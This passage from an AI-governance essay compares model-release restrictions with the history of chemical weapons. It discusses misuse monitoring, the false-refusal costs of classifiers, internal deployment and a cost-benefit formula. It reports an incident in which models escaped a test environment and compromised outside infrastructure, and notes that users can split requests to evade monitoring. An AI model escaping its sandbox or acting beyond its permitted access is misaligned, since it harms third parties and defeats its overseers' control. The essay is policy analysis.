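Developers can also watch how people use a hosted model, which no dye company could do with its chlorine after selling it. This strengthens the case Captain Mahan made in 1899 for waiting until the evidence is in, because waiting is much safer if one can act on the evidence quickly. Armies adopted gas too quickly for his plan to work, but a developer that detects misuse can block the account the same day or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

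But monitoring covers only what passes through the developer's service, not what a user does in a laboratory afterwards. A skilled user can also split a suspicious project into innocent-looking questions. Developers of open-weight models usually have nothing to monitor, so Mahan's argument is as weak for these models as it was for gas.

### Mostly harmless uses

Lewisite had no significant peaceful use, whereas most people use a general AI model for harmless things such as writing, programming or homework. A general model is therefore more like the German dye industry than like any weapon. Withholding the model entirely would be like closing the dye works in 1910 to prevent gas warfare.

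The comparison with the dye works, however, exaggerates how much legitimate use restriction would prevent. Nobody could have altered a dye factory to stop it making war gases without also stopping it making dyes and medicines. A developer can do something similar with a hosted model by blocking a few subjects. Ideally, a classifier would sort requests by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemicals, but it can only infer a user's purpose from the request.

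Classifiers produce many false alarms for each real attack when attackers are rare. In Anthropic's early tests, classifiers caused about 3,800 extra refusals in every million ordinary requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million is a serious attempt to make a weapon, and that the classifiers always catch it. They would then refuse about 3,800 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may be justified if the refused users lose a minute and the attacker could have killed thousands, but not if most of the refused users are vaccine researchers who cannot do their work.

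### What governments and companies do with their own models

Limits on public release would not have stopped the German or American gas programmes, because the governments that paid for the weapons also meant to use them. Germany could fire Clark I without publishing anything about it, and the US Army planned to use lewisite while keeping it secret, so a body that reviewed only public releases would not have reviewed either weapon.

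AI companies likewise use their strongest models before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Employees may also have versions without the usual safeguards, which they need for some safety tests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) highlights another internal use, automating the company's own AI research.

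Delaney and colleagues describe two main dangers. An employee might misuse or steal a model, or the model might do something harmful that nobody asked for. The second happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Models got out of their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. A rule that applied only at release could not have prevented this, because the harm came from an internal test.

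*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers' legal duties mostly begin when they release a system to outsiders. The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by contrast, bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them.

California's law and a very similar one in New York partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to report on them, normally every three months. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the developer's plan. The EU's AI Act does not state explicitly whether it covers internal use, although OpenAI did report the July incident to the European AI Office.

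Stricter limits on release could make this problem worse. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. The most capable models would then remain with a few companies, without the scrutiny that public release brings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the related concern that insiders could use such models to concentrate power. This is one of the better arguments for openness, though it supports wider access and outside inspection more strongly than publishing every model's weights.

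A ban on internal use would be a mistake, because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Reporting and inspection are more practical. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development itself. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards to cover risky uses out of public view. After the recent incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting and powers to investigate.

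Some of these reports should stay confidential. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the details of a company's defences against its own staff but not publishing them, since a dishonest employee could use them to get around those defences. Nieuwland's warning about a poisonous tar could likewise have helped someone who wanted to make the poison.

Reports to a government do little to control the government itself, and in 1918 governments were making the gas. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress forbid certain government uses of AI by default and approve exceptions one at a time, each with its own conditions. This would at least require someone outside the executive to examine a system before officials used it. But a legislature can be slow to restrain a programme that has powerful supporters, as the Senate was to ratify the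 Geneva Protocol.

The protocol may have influenced the United States anyway. President Franklin Roosevelt said in June 1943 that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed such weapons, according to NTI, an American arms-control organisation. The country never used its lewisite in combat, though fear of retaliation and the weapon's poor performance were probably also reasons. But a rule against use could at least apply to a government that already had the weapon, when a rule about publication would have come too late.

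### When a restriction is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who the attackers are and what else they could use. A restriction is worthwhile if

$$p \times L \times r > B,$$

where $p$ is the chance of serious misuse without the restriction, $L$ is the loss it would cause, $r$ is the share of the expected loss that the restriction would avert, and $B$ is the benefit people would forgo. The earlier calculation about waiting to publish a model's weights in effect assumed that $r$ was 1.

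As an invented example, suppose $p$ is 0.02, $L$ is 1,000 and $B$ is 6, so the expected loss is 20. The restriction is worthwhile if it averts half of that loss, since 10 is more than $B$, but not if it averts only a tenth, or 2. It breaks even when $r$ is 6/20, or 0.3.

A short staged delay might lose 1 unit of value and prevent 1.6 units of harm. It prevents slightly less harm than the full restriction at $r = 0.1$, but is worthwhile because it loses much less value. If $r$ is really 0.5, however, the full restriction is better, with a net gain of 4 against 0.6 for the delay.

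If the developer thinks 0.5 and 0.1 are equally likely values of $r$, the average is 0.3, so full restriction only breaks even and the delay is the better choice. If the developer could find out the true value before choosing between full restriction and release, it would restrict only when $r$ was 0.5, for an average gain of 2. Better evidence about $r$ would therefore be valuable, if it could be obtained.

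Evidence about $r$ is harder to obtain than evidence about the other terms. Developers can test a model's abilities and look for attempts at misuse to help estimate $p$. They can estimate $L$ from past attacks and epidemics, and $B$ from what users do with the model. These estimates may be very poor, as the newspaper claims about lewisite were, but better testing can improve them. Estimating $r$ requires comparing what happens under the restriction with what would have happened without it, and we can observe only one of the two.

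The share of expected harm that a restriction prevents, $r$, depends partly on who would do the harm. Suppose a restriction stops four-fifths of the harm from individuals and none from governments. Then $r$ is 0.5 if individuals account for five-eighths of the expected harm, but 0.1 if they account for one-eighth. Nobody has reliable figures for these shares, partly because attackers hide and serious attacks are rare.

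Trials with novices are of limited help in this decision. Active Site estimated that a model made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely. If the same were true of a whole attack, and the same people would have attempted it without the model, then withholding the model would avert at most $1 - 1/1.4$ of the harm, or about 29 per cent. That is just below the break-even point in the example. But the trial's plausible range gives values of $r$ from below zero to 0.62, so a developer could use the trial to defend either releasing the model or withholding it.

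A value below zero is also possible outside the laboratory, and would mean that the restriction caused more harm than it prevented. This could happen, for example, if the restriction kept an AI model from defenders who needed it more than attackers did, as it can in Commey's model.

The value also changes with time. If the harm would be spread evenly over time and a rival publishes an equally capable model after six months, even a perfect restriction prevents at most half of the harm over one year and a tenth of the harm over five years. Defenders can prevent more if they use the six months to make lasting repairs, as they did with Mythos Preview. If every developer followed the same rule, the delay might be much longer, so $r$ can be small for one company but large for a government that regulates them all.

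Experience does not settle the matter afterwards either, as the delayed release of GPT-2 showed. The most informative result was the copy that two graduates published, because it showed how soon others could supply a substitute.
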